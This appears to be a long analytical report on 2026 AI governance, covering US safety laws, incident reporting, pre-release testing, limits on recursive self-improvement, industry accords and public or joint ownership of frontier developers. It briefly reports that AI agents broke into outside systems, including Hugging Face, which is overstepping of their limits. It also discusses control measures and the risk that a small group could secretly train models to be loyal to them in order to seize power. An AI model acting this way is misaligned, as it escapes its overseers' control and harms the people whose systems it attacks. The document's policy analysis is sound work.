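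Real fines in the United States are much smaller. California and New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, and Anthropic takes in that much revenue about every eight minutes. Such a fine may be enough to make a company publish a document, since publishing costs little, but it would hardly make one delay a profitable model. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or about $2 billion for Anthropic at its recent rate of revenue.

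### Eight American measures

The table lists the main American laws and proposals, roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

| Measure | Main requirement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | In force since January |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, with faster reports | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual independent audits as well | Takes effect in January 2027, audits from 2028 |
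| The June executive order | Government access to models before release | In operation, formally voluntary |
| California's AB 1 | Evaluators chosen by the state, and emergency orders | Introduced December 7 |
| Amodei's five principles | Mandatory tests, a power to block models, limits on speed | Proposal |
| California's SB 27 | Limits on the computing power used for AI research | Introduced December 7 |
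| The Sanders–Casar bill | A ban on superintelligence | Introduced in September |

### Disclosure and audits

California's SB 53 puts most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. They must publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York uses the same revenue threshold but requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026).

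California can also fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. This gives some legal force to promises that used to be voluntary, but the company still writes the framework and can amend it. The law may also discourage precise promises. A company risks a fine if it promises to test every model for two weeks and stops after ten days, but it risks very little if it promises only "appropriate" testing.

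Independent audits have a similar limitation. Illinois was the first state to require them every year (law firm Morrison Foerster, "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI", July 2026). An auditor can find out whether a company did what it said it would, which outsiders could previously only guess. But a company with an undemanding framework can pass easily.

The summer's accidents exposed a gap in the reporting rules. According to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), it is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face. SB 53 counts a loss of control as critical if it kills or injures someone, and these agents only broke into computers. Much of what the public knows about such incidents comes from what companies chose to disclose.

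Bauer-Kahan's bill, AB 1, would cover incidents of this kind and shorten the deadline to 24 hours, or one hour if lives are in imminent danger. Developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before internal use as well as before release. A state emergency office could issue orders to contain an incident. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *RTFB* that the bill would treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk and lower the computing threshold for covered models to a tenth of SB 53's.

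AB 1 would also place embedded evaluators, assigned by the state, in developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research. Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR at any time, but a company covered by AB 1 could not remove an evaluator who asked difficult questions.

### Access before release

In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give federal agencies access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The order is voluntary and disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the result as a de facto licensing system, in which a developer needs the government's consent. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.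 Developers that have seen these interventions may not feel free to refuse early access to their own models.

A compulsory month of testing would suit the numerical example, because nobody falls behind if everyone waits. But the administration has not published its framework, and Conner notes that outsiders don't know which models it covers. Officials were still withholding this information in early November, The Information reported in "Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework" (November 2026). A common rule does little to reassure a developer that can't tell whether its rivals face the same wait.

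### Limits on speed

Amodei came to favor stricter regulation during 2026. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to airliners, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify before they carry passengers. He wanted qualified outsiders to test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, the government could block the release of a model that failed. He argued against going further until the dangers were clearer.

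By November 30 he wanted to go further. His five principles for a federal law would require that:

1. developers assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents;
2. government agencies or licensed testers examine every frontier model, with a government power to block its training and internal use as well as its release;
3. every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators;
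4. a speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a new model can help to build its successors;
5. the law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Extending the rules to training and internal use is the most important change, because a new model, unlike a new airliner, can help design its successor before going on sale. The fifth principle is probably the hardest to put into practice, because it requires a measure of capability and the companies have not agreed on one.

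Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks shows why a company would want such limits in law. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial", because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose almost half of it by waiting six weeks while its rivals continued, but would keep all of it if the law made them wait too.

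A week after Amodei's essay, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, in California. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Becker presented it with the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta. According to Mowshowitz, the bill would mainly cap the share of computing power that a company may use for AI research, require minimum spending on safety and security, and impose a delay before new models can do such research. The bill could also lead to limits on the growth of capabilities, which officials would adjust over time.

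The cap on computing would slow a company's AI research without setting a maximum, because it limits the share of chips used for research. Under a 40% cap, a company with a million chips could use 400,000 of them for research. If it bought another million to serve more customers, it could use 800,000. The cap would also restrict a laboratory with few customers more than a company with many, because the laboratory has little else to do with its chips. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, likes other parts of SB 27 but worries about the cap. Mowshowitz endorses the whole bill. A year earlier he would not have endorsed one like it, for fear that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively, but he changed his mind because he thinks recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away.

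### Prohibition

The Sanders–Casar bill would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need approval to deploy advanced systems. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means dissolution.

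A developer that expects to win a market worth trillions of dollars might treat even a $2 billion fine as a business expense, but it would find it much harder to persuade its engineers to risk prison.

The definition is more questionable. The summary covers any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks. AI models now write software, translate, forecast and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. A prosecutor could argue that some products already on sale meet this definition. The magazine Reason (November 2026) made a similar complaint in "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...". A court might read the words more narrowly, but few engineers would risk a 20-year sentence on that possibility.

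Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind who endorse the bill, but gives it little chance of passing in a Republican Congress. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason. The California package described in KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) includes a moratorium on self-improving AI and would require emergency shutdown plans.

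### States or Congress

State laws can reach every large American developer, since none would want to give up customers in California and New York. However, Congress can override those laws. In June, six House members from both parties released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains that the draft would suspend state rules on AI development for three years. It would also require large developers to publish frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. The maximum penalty for a three-month violation would be about $90 million, close to the gain from releasing early in the numerical example.

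Companies prefer one set of rules to fifty, and a single federal rule would hold all American developers to the same standard, but it might be weak. Brad Carson, a former congressman who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft federal rule would turn today's minimum requirements into the maximum. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that the draft could conflict with some of the new California proposals. Anthropic would accept Congress replacing state safety laws only if the federal law were at least as strict, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

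Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks Republicans may now be willing to cooperate. If Cohen is right, new binding rules will have to come from the states until at least 2029.

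### The White House Accord

The administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, as the vice president stressed on September 29, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. That day Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the six as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord calls for four layers of oversight in each company:

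1. controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people.

This is a sensible design. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that heard directly from the safety staff might have asked more questions.

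But the accord has no penalty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes Trump as calling it "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. In the numerical example, that amounts to a fine of zero, apart from any embarrassment a company would suffer for breaking its word. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, nor did any Chinese developer. None of the four layers limits how fast a company develops AI, so a company could comply fully and still race.

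Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. It may be more useful as a draft of a law than as a promise. The text acknowledges that governments might later turn these measures into law. Six leading companies have now agreed in writing that outside audits are reasonable, so they would find it awkward to oppose a law requiring such audits.

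### Whether large companies would capture the rules

Sacks accused Anthropic and OpenAI of seeking regulatory capture, by which he meant that large companies support rules they can easily afford because smaller rivals can't. Suppose audits, evaluators and reports cost every developer $10 million a year. That is about a tenth of the research budget of a company just above AB 1's $100 million threshold, but a thousandth of a $10 billion budget.

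Mistral, a French developer much smaller than the American leaders, has complained about the burden of Europe's rules. In July 2025 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined the heads of more than forty other European companies in asking the EU to postpone important parts of its AI Act for two years. They called the rules unclear and overlapping. Large companies such as Airbus also signed the request, so the complaint was not only about size. That month, Mistral agreed to follow the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which suggests that it objected more to uncertainty than to safety work. Meta, which could easily have afforded to comply, refused to sign the code.

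Mowshowitz answers the charge of regulatory capture by arguing that AB 1 and SB 27 restrict only frontier developers, and so put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. This argument is convincing for SB 27, because no company gains an obvious advantage from limits on its own research. It is less convincing for AB 1, because the bill's costs would burden a mid-sized developer more than Google. A higher threshold would help mid-sized developers, but it would also exempt a fairly small developer that had copied a dangerous model cheaply.

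The clearest evidence so far suggests that industry influence weakens rules. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by technology companies weakened SB 53 before it passed, and that the final version dropped safety and liability provisions. This is also regulatory capture, but a stricter law would be the remedy.

American aviation had both a captured regulator and a fairly successful one. From 1938 to 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge, and it did not admit a single new major airline. Congress then ended these controls but kept the FAA's safety rules, and flying became cheaper and safer. A rule that requires models to pass tests is therefore less worrying than a rule about who may build them, although an expensive enough test can also keep new developers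 out.

### Whether regulators know enough

Amodei accepts that officials often lack the information to regulate well. He adds that a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily, and that Congress can take years to act while AI changes completely. SB 53 supports this concern, because the legislature passed it in September 2025 with a threshold of 10^26 operations, and AB 1, which came 15 months later, would lower that to 10^25.

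Governments could license private testers, who can pay higher salaries and learn faster than the government. But if developers choose and pay their testers, they may pick the most lenient. Anthropic's June proposal would deal with this "evaluator shopping" by rating evaluators and assigning them to companies. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would also require regular reports on each developer's overall risk, so that evaluators could use more than a single model's test results.

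The FAA's record shows why regulators need independence from the companies they oversee. The FAA let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX because they knew the aircraft better than FAA staff did. Two of these airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after Boeing had failed to explain fully how a new flight control system worked. Even so, flying is very safe, and the FAA and other authorities grounded the 737 MAX until Boeing had changed it. A regulator that knows less than the company can still be useful if it can demand evidence and stop the product from being used.

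Legislators can also keep up with AI by stating a general goal in law and letting officials change the details. SB 27 does this with its limits on speed. This approach avoids a new vote every time the technology changes, but it gives officials considerable power over individual companies.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

The events of June 2026 are the best test so far of how the American government might use such power. On June 8, Heath (2026) warned in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that Trump's new order relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking. Four days later, the government issued its directive against Anthropic, which formally concerned foreign use of the company's Mythos and Fable models, according to Hendrix (2026) in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Anthropic went without its best products for 19 days,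 until the models returned on July 1. This was a much heavier penalty than the fines in the state laws, because Anthropic earns billions of dollars a month and its rivals release comparable models within weeks.

The government's action had some justification, because Mythos was a powerful hacking tool and ordinary rulemaking would have taken months. Any serious safety law probably needs an emergency power. But the Commerce Department used export controls, which Congress did not design for judging whether a model is safe, against a company already in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon. The government also gave Anthropic an order but OpenAI only a request. It may have had good reasons for the difference, such as the greater abilities of Anthropic's models, but nobody can check without published criteria. If a company suspects that officials punish it for its politics, it has a reason to seek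 allies in Washington and less reason to make its models safer.

Some developers evidently found this unpredictability worse than regulation. By the end of June, PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) described parts of the industry as longing for rules like the previous administration's. Hendrix took the episode as evidence that developers need a more stable regulatory system.

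Amodei wants officials to follow a defined procedure when they block a model, with protection against political favoritism. American law has a precedent for limiting the power to license. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state film censorship law because it did not guarantee a prompt decision by a judge. The Court also placed the burden of proof on the censor. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether the First Amendment protects a model's weights as speech, but would still build similar protections into any licensing system. Under a law with such protections, the Commerce Department would have had to justify the June directive to a judge quickly, and OpenAI could have read the judge's decision to learn what requirements its next model would have to meet.

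## Public and joint ownership of frontier AI

Under a safety law, a developer's owners have as much incentive to hurry as before, so they gain by going right up to the legal limit and by lobbying to loosen it. Changing who owns a frontier developer, or who profits from it, could weaken that incentive. Most proposals copy an existing institution, and they differ mainly in how much competition they would leave.

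| Proposal | Who decides | Who pays | Who gets access | What happens to rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National project | One government | Its taxpayers | Whoever the government chooses | Ends at home, continues between countries |
| Laboratory like CERN, the European physics center | Member states, with one vote each | Members, according to national income | Mostly scientists | Continues, with one more competitor |
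| Company like Intelsat, the satellite network | Member states, with votes weighted by investment | Members and other investors | Members and paying customers | Ends among members, though contractors still compete |
| MAGIC, a single multinational laboratory | Member states | Member states | Member states | Ends, if everyone else stops |
| Utility regulation | Private owners, at prices a commission sets | Customers | Anyone who pays the regulated price | Continues, or gives way to a regulated monopoly |
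| Mutual insurer | Developers, as joint owners of the insurer | Developers, through premiums | No change | Continues, but accidents cost rivals money too |
| Public stake | Private managers and a public fund | Existing shareholders | No change | Continues under a partly shared owner |
| Windfall Clause, a promise to share huge profits | Each company | The company, if it earns enough | No change | Continues for a smaller prize |

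### Nationalization

The simplest plan is for a government to take over the leading developers. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Alex Karp, who runs the defense software company Palantir, warned other executives in June that supporters of nationalization had the momentum, according to Fortune (2026).

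One obstacle to public ownership is the price. The American Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. Anthropic alone would cost $1.75 trillion at its value after its first day of trading, or about a quarter of what the federal government spends in a year.

Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, would avoid this cost by waiting for the companies to fail. They would turn the research side into national laboratories under Congress and run the data centers like local water or power companies. Congress could then limit training according to its cost and public benefit, whereas rival companies now repeat one another's training runs to impress investors.

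The proposal dates from August, when AI stocks looked weak. Three months later investors were eager to buy Anthropic's shares, so the expected opportunity has not come. The proposed budget also looks small. The proposal cites the about $200 billion of research and development that Congress manages, but Anthropic's spending commitments alone are more than four times that. The public laboratory would also pay researchers like civil servants and let dissatisfied ones leave. If even one rich private developer survived, many of the best researchers would probably go there, and the public laboratory would fall behind.

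R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control in the name of safety or fairness. That is a good reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it can't show that they are always wrong, since few people regret that governments took control of nuclear weapons.

### Public stakes and shared profits

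A government could also take partial ownership of a company. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June 2026 that would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales (Roll Call, 2026). A seven-member commission would vote the shares, and the president would nominate its members from bipartisan lists from Congress. Companies such as Google would have to separate their AI business from the rest.

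The fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. A 5% annual payout would be $350 billion, enough to cover those payments. But Anthropic made an operating loss last quarter and OpenAI is spending more cash than it brings in, so much of the money would have to come from selling shares. If the fund sold 5% of its shares every year, its stake in each company would fall from 50% to about 30% after ten years, and the commission would lose votes as the stake shrank.

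The bill would give the commission little financial reason to favor a race among American developers, an effect its supporters rarely mention. Suppose two companies are competing for a $100 billion market, and one could raise its chance of winning from 50% to 60% by skipping a safety test. Its private owners would expect to gain $10 billion. A fund that owned half of each company would expect to gain nothing, because whatever one company won the other would lose. The founders would still own shares in only one company, however, so the commission would have to be willing to overrule them. Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, wants the government to have equal representation on each board for this kind of purpose.

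Public ownership could also make the government less willing to slow AI down. If a six-month pause cut the fund's value by 10%, the public would lose $700 billion. The American Action Forum, a center-right policy institute, has the opposite worry, that government officials on company boards would slow innovation. Sanders would accept some slowing, since he wants the public to be able to slow AI down.

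The idea has unexpected supporters. According to another American Action Forum article, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in April, and President Trump has talked about "partnerships" in which the government would share AI companies' profits. Tom's Hardware reports that Altman privately suggested a 5% public stake in every leading developer, though no other developer had signaled that it would join. A 5% stake would bring in money but very little control. According to Fortune (2026), Trump hinted that he liked public stakes, while David Sacks, his former AI adviser, publicly opposed the Sanders bill.

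In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, a voluntary commitment by AI companies, made in advance, to give away part of any enormous profits they later earn. Suppose a company promises 20% of its profits above 1% of world output, or roughly $1.2 trillion a year. If it earned $2 trillion, it would give away $160 billion and keep $1.84 trillion, or 92%. No company has ever earned close to that much, so the promise costs little to make today. It would spread the benefits of AI but do little to discourage a race, because the winner would still keep most of its profits.

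### Utilities and insurers

Under utility regulation, a company stays privately owned, but a commission sets its prices to cover its costs and provide a fair return on the capital it has invested. The company must also serve every customer on similar terms. An AI utility with $100 billion of data centers and an allowed return of 9%, for example, could earn $9 billion a year.

That formula gives the company a reason to invest too much, as the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson pointed out in 1962. If it built another $100 billion of data centers and the commission approved them, its permitted profit would double. That is a bad incentive in an industry that some people want to slow down. Many American states have a useful remedy in utility law, which requires a power company to prove that a new plant is needed before building it. A commission could require the same for a data center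 used for training. Schneier and Sanders would apply the utility model only to running AI models, where it fits better because the best models are fairly interchangeable and customers mostly want them to be cheap and reliable.

A mutual insurer would change the developers' incentives without changing who owns them. American nuclear operators have a system of this kind. If one reactor has a serious accident, federal law can make every operator pay up to about $166 million for each reactor it owns, so the operators have a strong interest in one another's safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they founded an institute to inspect their plants, and a mutual insurer they own uses the institute's ratings to help set premiums.

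*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recommends something similar for frontier AI. Developers would have a legal duty to insure against catastrophes, which would encourage them to form a mutual. The mutual would give them a reason to inspect one another, and careless developers would pay more. It would not have enough money for the worst cases. If five developers each pledged $50 billion, the total of $250 billion would cover one-fortieth of the cost of the $10 trillion accident imagined earlier. The developers might also agree to be lenient with one another, though they would be risking their own money.

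### CERN and MAGIC

Twelve European countries founded CERN in the 1950s because none of them could afford a large particle accelerator alone. Each member has one vote on CERN's council and contributes according to its national income. The founding treaty bars CERN from military work and requires it to publish its results.

In July 2024, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen promised a European AI research council modeled on CERN, and the Commission started a pilot in November 2025 with about €107 million. That money can support useful science, but it would not pay for one frontier model. A more ambitious plan from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, would cost an estimated €30 to €35 billion over its first three years.

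A CERN for AI would be a good place for safety research, which companies neglect because the benefits go to everyone. It would be less suitable for building the most capable models. CERN had no commercial competitors in particle physics, but an AI laboratory would have several, and they would read everything it published. A duty to publish would also be dangerous if the laboratory discovered a way to build a better hacking tool.

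In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), a secretive laboratory that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member countries would fund it together and share the benefits, and everyone else would have to stay below a limit on the computing power used in training. This would end the race among developers rather than slow it, but only if every country with large data centers accepted the limit. A country that refused would have only one competitor, MAGIC, which would be proceeding cautiously.

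### How Intelsat divided ownership and votes

Intelsat ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites. In the early 1960s the United States had most of the technology, and its allies wanted access to it and some influence over its use. The US government also wanted to keep the telephone company AT&T from building a monopoly that would serve mainly rich countries, according to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the research organization Forethought.

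In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company with a public task. Telephone companies and other carriers owned half of it, and ordinary investors owned the other half. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries set up Intelsat to own the communications satellites. Members invested and voted in proportion to their expected use of the system. COMSAT managed the network and hired other companies to build the equipment.

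The founding agreement gave the United States 61% of the votes. (Forethought gives 60.1%, which is probably an error, because its other figures are consistent only with 61%.) Countries that joined later could have at most 17% between them, and every founder's share would shrink in proportion. The American share could therefore never fall below 0.83 × 61%, or about 50.6%.

The most important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, not just a majority. Canada, Japan and Australia together had 8.5%, so at least one European country had to agree. If all the Europeans opposed a launch contract, it would fail, because the other four countries had 69.5% of the votes and needed 73.5%. After 60 days of deadlock, however, the extra requirement for budgets, contracts and launches fell to 8.5%, the combined share of Canada, Japan and Australia. The Europeans could therefore delay such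 a decision but could not block it forever unless one of those three joined them. In practice, the members decided most things unanimously.

Members also got satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the inventions and technical data. Their companies received contracts only if the price and quality were competitive.

The project moved quickly because the Americans had promised to renegotiate the agreement later. The members signed two years after Congress acted, and the satellites covered the world by 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. From 1973 a new agreement capped the American vote at 40%, took management away from COMSAT in stages and made it easier to set up regional competitors. Joint ownership postponed commercial rivalry by some years. Intelsat had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade before regional satellites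 and fiber-optic cables ended it, and the members privatized Intelsat in 2001.

### An Intelsat for AI

Forethought applies this model to AI in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, chosen because they already share intelligence or are essential to the chip supply chain. They would ban frontier training outside the project, and the project would hire companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind to do the work.

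The United States would have 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would share 10% without paying, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, though companies could not vote. Ordinary questions would need a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Decisions about a model's basic aims or its release would need two-thirds of the votes and six of the nine founders, so the United States could block them but would need at least five other founders to pass them. If every share carried a vote, the nine founders together would have 67%, just enough to pass such a decision without anyone else.

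Intelsat's voting system is probably the part that would transfer best to AI, because the United States is unlikely to join a project in which the other members could overrule it. The conditions of the 1960s are harder to reproduce. The American government controlled the country's rockets and had paid for much of the early satellite research, while private companies now own the best models and nearly all the chips. COMSAT raised $200 million from investors, about $2 billion in today's money. A similar project for AI would have to satisfy shareholders whose companies are worth trillions. It would be helped by the fact that the United States depends on Dutch machines and Asian factories for its chips, which gives American allies more bargaining power than they had over satellites.

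The proposal would not slow AI down at first, because the project would fund training runs three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. The aim is to get far enough ahead to pause safely at a critical moment. This makes sense only if the project does then pause, and governments that had spent enormous sums to get ahead might find it difficult to stop.

### The Baruch Plan

Intelsat's founders did not need Soviet consent. The American plan for international ownership of atomic energy did, and it failed.

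In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal concluded that inspectors alone could not enforce a ban on atomic bombs, because the same uranium and many of the same plants could serve peaceful or military purposes. The committee proposed an international authority to own the uranium and run the dangerous plants. This would make inspection much easier, because a government would break the rules just by having a uranium mine, and inspectors would not need to guess what it meant to do with the uranium. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that no country could gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its territory.

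The financier Bernard Baruch presented a stricter version of the plan to the United Nations that June. Violators would face certain punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape it. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. Within days the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban and destroy the weapons first and work out the controls later. He also insisted on keeping the veto.

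Each side asked the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan required the Soviets to open their country and abandon their bomb program while the Americans still had bombs, and Gromyko's required the Americans to give up their monopoly in return for a promise. In December a UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it. Stalin's program was already under way, and he might well have rejected any version of the plan.

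An international AI project would face the same problem of who goes first. A country can dismantle a bomb in front of inspectors, but it cannot prove that it has deleted every copy of a model, and its researchers would still know how to build another. However, an authority could count the most advanced chips more easily than it could have found every uranium deposit in 1946, because only a handful of factories make them. Forethought's plan addresses the problem of who goes first by letting the leader keep most of its advantage, including half of the data centers. The United States could join more easily on those terms, but countries that fear it would find joining harder.

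### Whether one project is worse than several

People want joint ownership partly because they fear that one company will become too powerful, but merging the leading developers would create an organization more powerful than any of them. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson make this objection in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They tentatively conclude that merging Western projects would probably do more harm than good, though they consider the question very uncertain.

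They give several reasons why power would become more concentrated. A single project would have all the computing power, and no competitor would have the expertise or the motive to expose its misconduct. It could keep its best models to itself, because it would not need to sell them to stay in business. It would also work closely with the government, which would remove another independent center of power. In the worst case, a few people could secretly train the project's models to be loyal to them and use those models to seize control of the country. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice.

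Hadshar and Davidson also doubt that a merger would improve safety much. Western companies would stop racing each other, but regulation might achieve much of that without a merger, and China might respond to a merger by speeding up. A single project would be easier to protect from theft, but it would also be a more attractive target.

Some evidence since 2024 weakens their case. Regulating the race between Western companies seemed "pretty feasible" to them, but two years later the United States has no binding federal limits, and competition has made companies' own promises more conditional. Other events support their case. The government ordered Anthropic to withdraw its best models but did not publish the criteria it used, and officials in charge of the only AI project would have had far more power than this.

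Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts, who gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if policies stayed the same. They also ranked the centralization of power among the five most severe risks. Assuming practical safety measures were in place, they put the chance of a catastrophe from competition at 10% or less, but still put the chance from centralization above 10%. These are opinions, and the experts may have had quite different catastrophes in mind. Still, the estimates suggest that a dangerous race is easier to fix than a dangerous monopoly, which is a reason not to end a race by creating a monopoly.

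Hadshar and Davidson asked what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its rules. One answer, better than a written promise, is to divide control physically. Forethought's 2026 plan would encrypt the finished model and give each founding country a piece of the key, with six of the nine pieces needed to unlock it. Every founder would also have access to switches that could shut down the data centers. But a model has to be unlocked to run, and while it is running, the country that hosts the computers might be able to copy it or disconnect the switches.

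A treaty could restrict the project, for instance by requiring most founders to consent before it releases a model. The treaty would work well against slow or open violations, but poorly against a government that already had the most powerful AI and no longer needed its partners.

The third reply is shared access. Hadshar and Davidson suggest a project that would do only the first stage of training and safety tests, then supply models nearly as good as its best to private companies, which would adapt them and compete for customers. The public project could not charge monopoly prices or use AI to lobby for itself. But the companies might race in reinforcement learning, as Kaplan feared they would under a limit on pretraining. The project would then have to control reinforcement learning too, which would make it more powerful again.

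They also describe a way to get much of the benefit without a merger. Companies would stay separate but would need a central body's approval to train any much more capable model. This is closer to licensing than to ownership, and it leaves competitors who can notice if one of them misbehaves.

### Ownership inside the companies

A company can also change its own structure so that its investors have less power. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to show how this can matter. Musk offered so much money that Twitter's directors more or less had to accept, even if they thought he would be a bad owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern.

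The duty to weigh a public purpose protects directors who want to put safety first, but it does little to compel others to do so. The company has wide freedom to decide what counts as a benefit. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how directors weigh that purpose, and in a listed company they need at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A member of the public harmed by an AI system could not sue under this rule.

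OpenAI had a formally stronger arrangement because a nonprofit controlled the whole company. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within five days with a mostly new board. The directors had the legal power to remove him but could not force employees to stay and work for someone else.

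In December 2024 OpenAI announced a restructuring that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the company. Its investors had a strong interest in the restructuring. SoftBank, for example, could have cut a $40 billion funding round to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge.

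The final deal, in October 2025, gave the nonprofit about 26% of the shares and let it appoint and remove the directors. Delaware's attorney general also secured a rule that directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, in decisions about safety and security. But the deal removed the limit on investors' returns, and nearly the same people sat on both boards. Investors got most of what they wanted financially, and the nonprofit kept its control largely because two public officials could object.

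Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 tested its trust, which elects four of the company's seven directors. The founders have enough votes to elect the other three. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) observes that this arrangement protects long-term research from impatient investors but leaves a small group with great authority. *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, 2026) had predicted that some investors might pay less because of the company's public duties, but any such discount did not prevent a record share sale.

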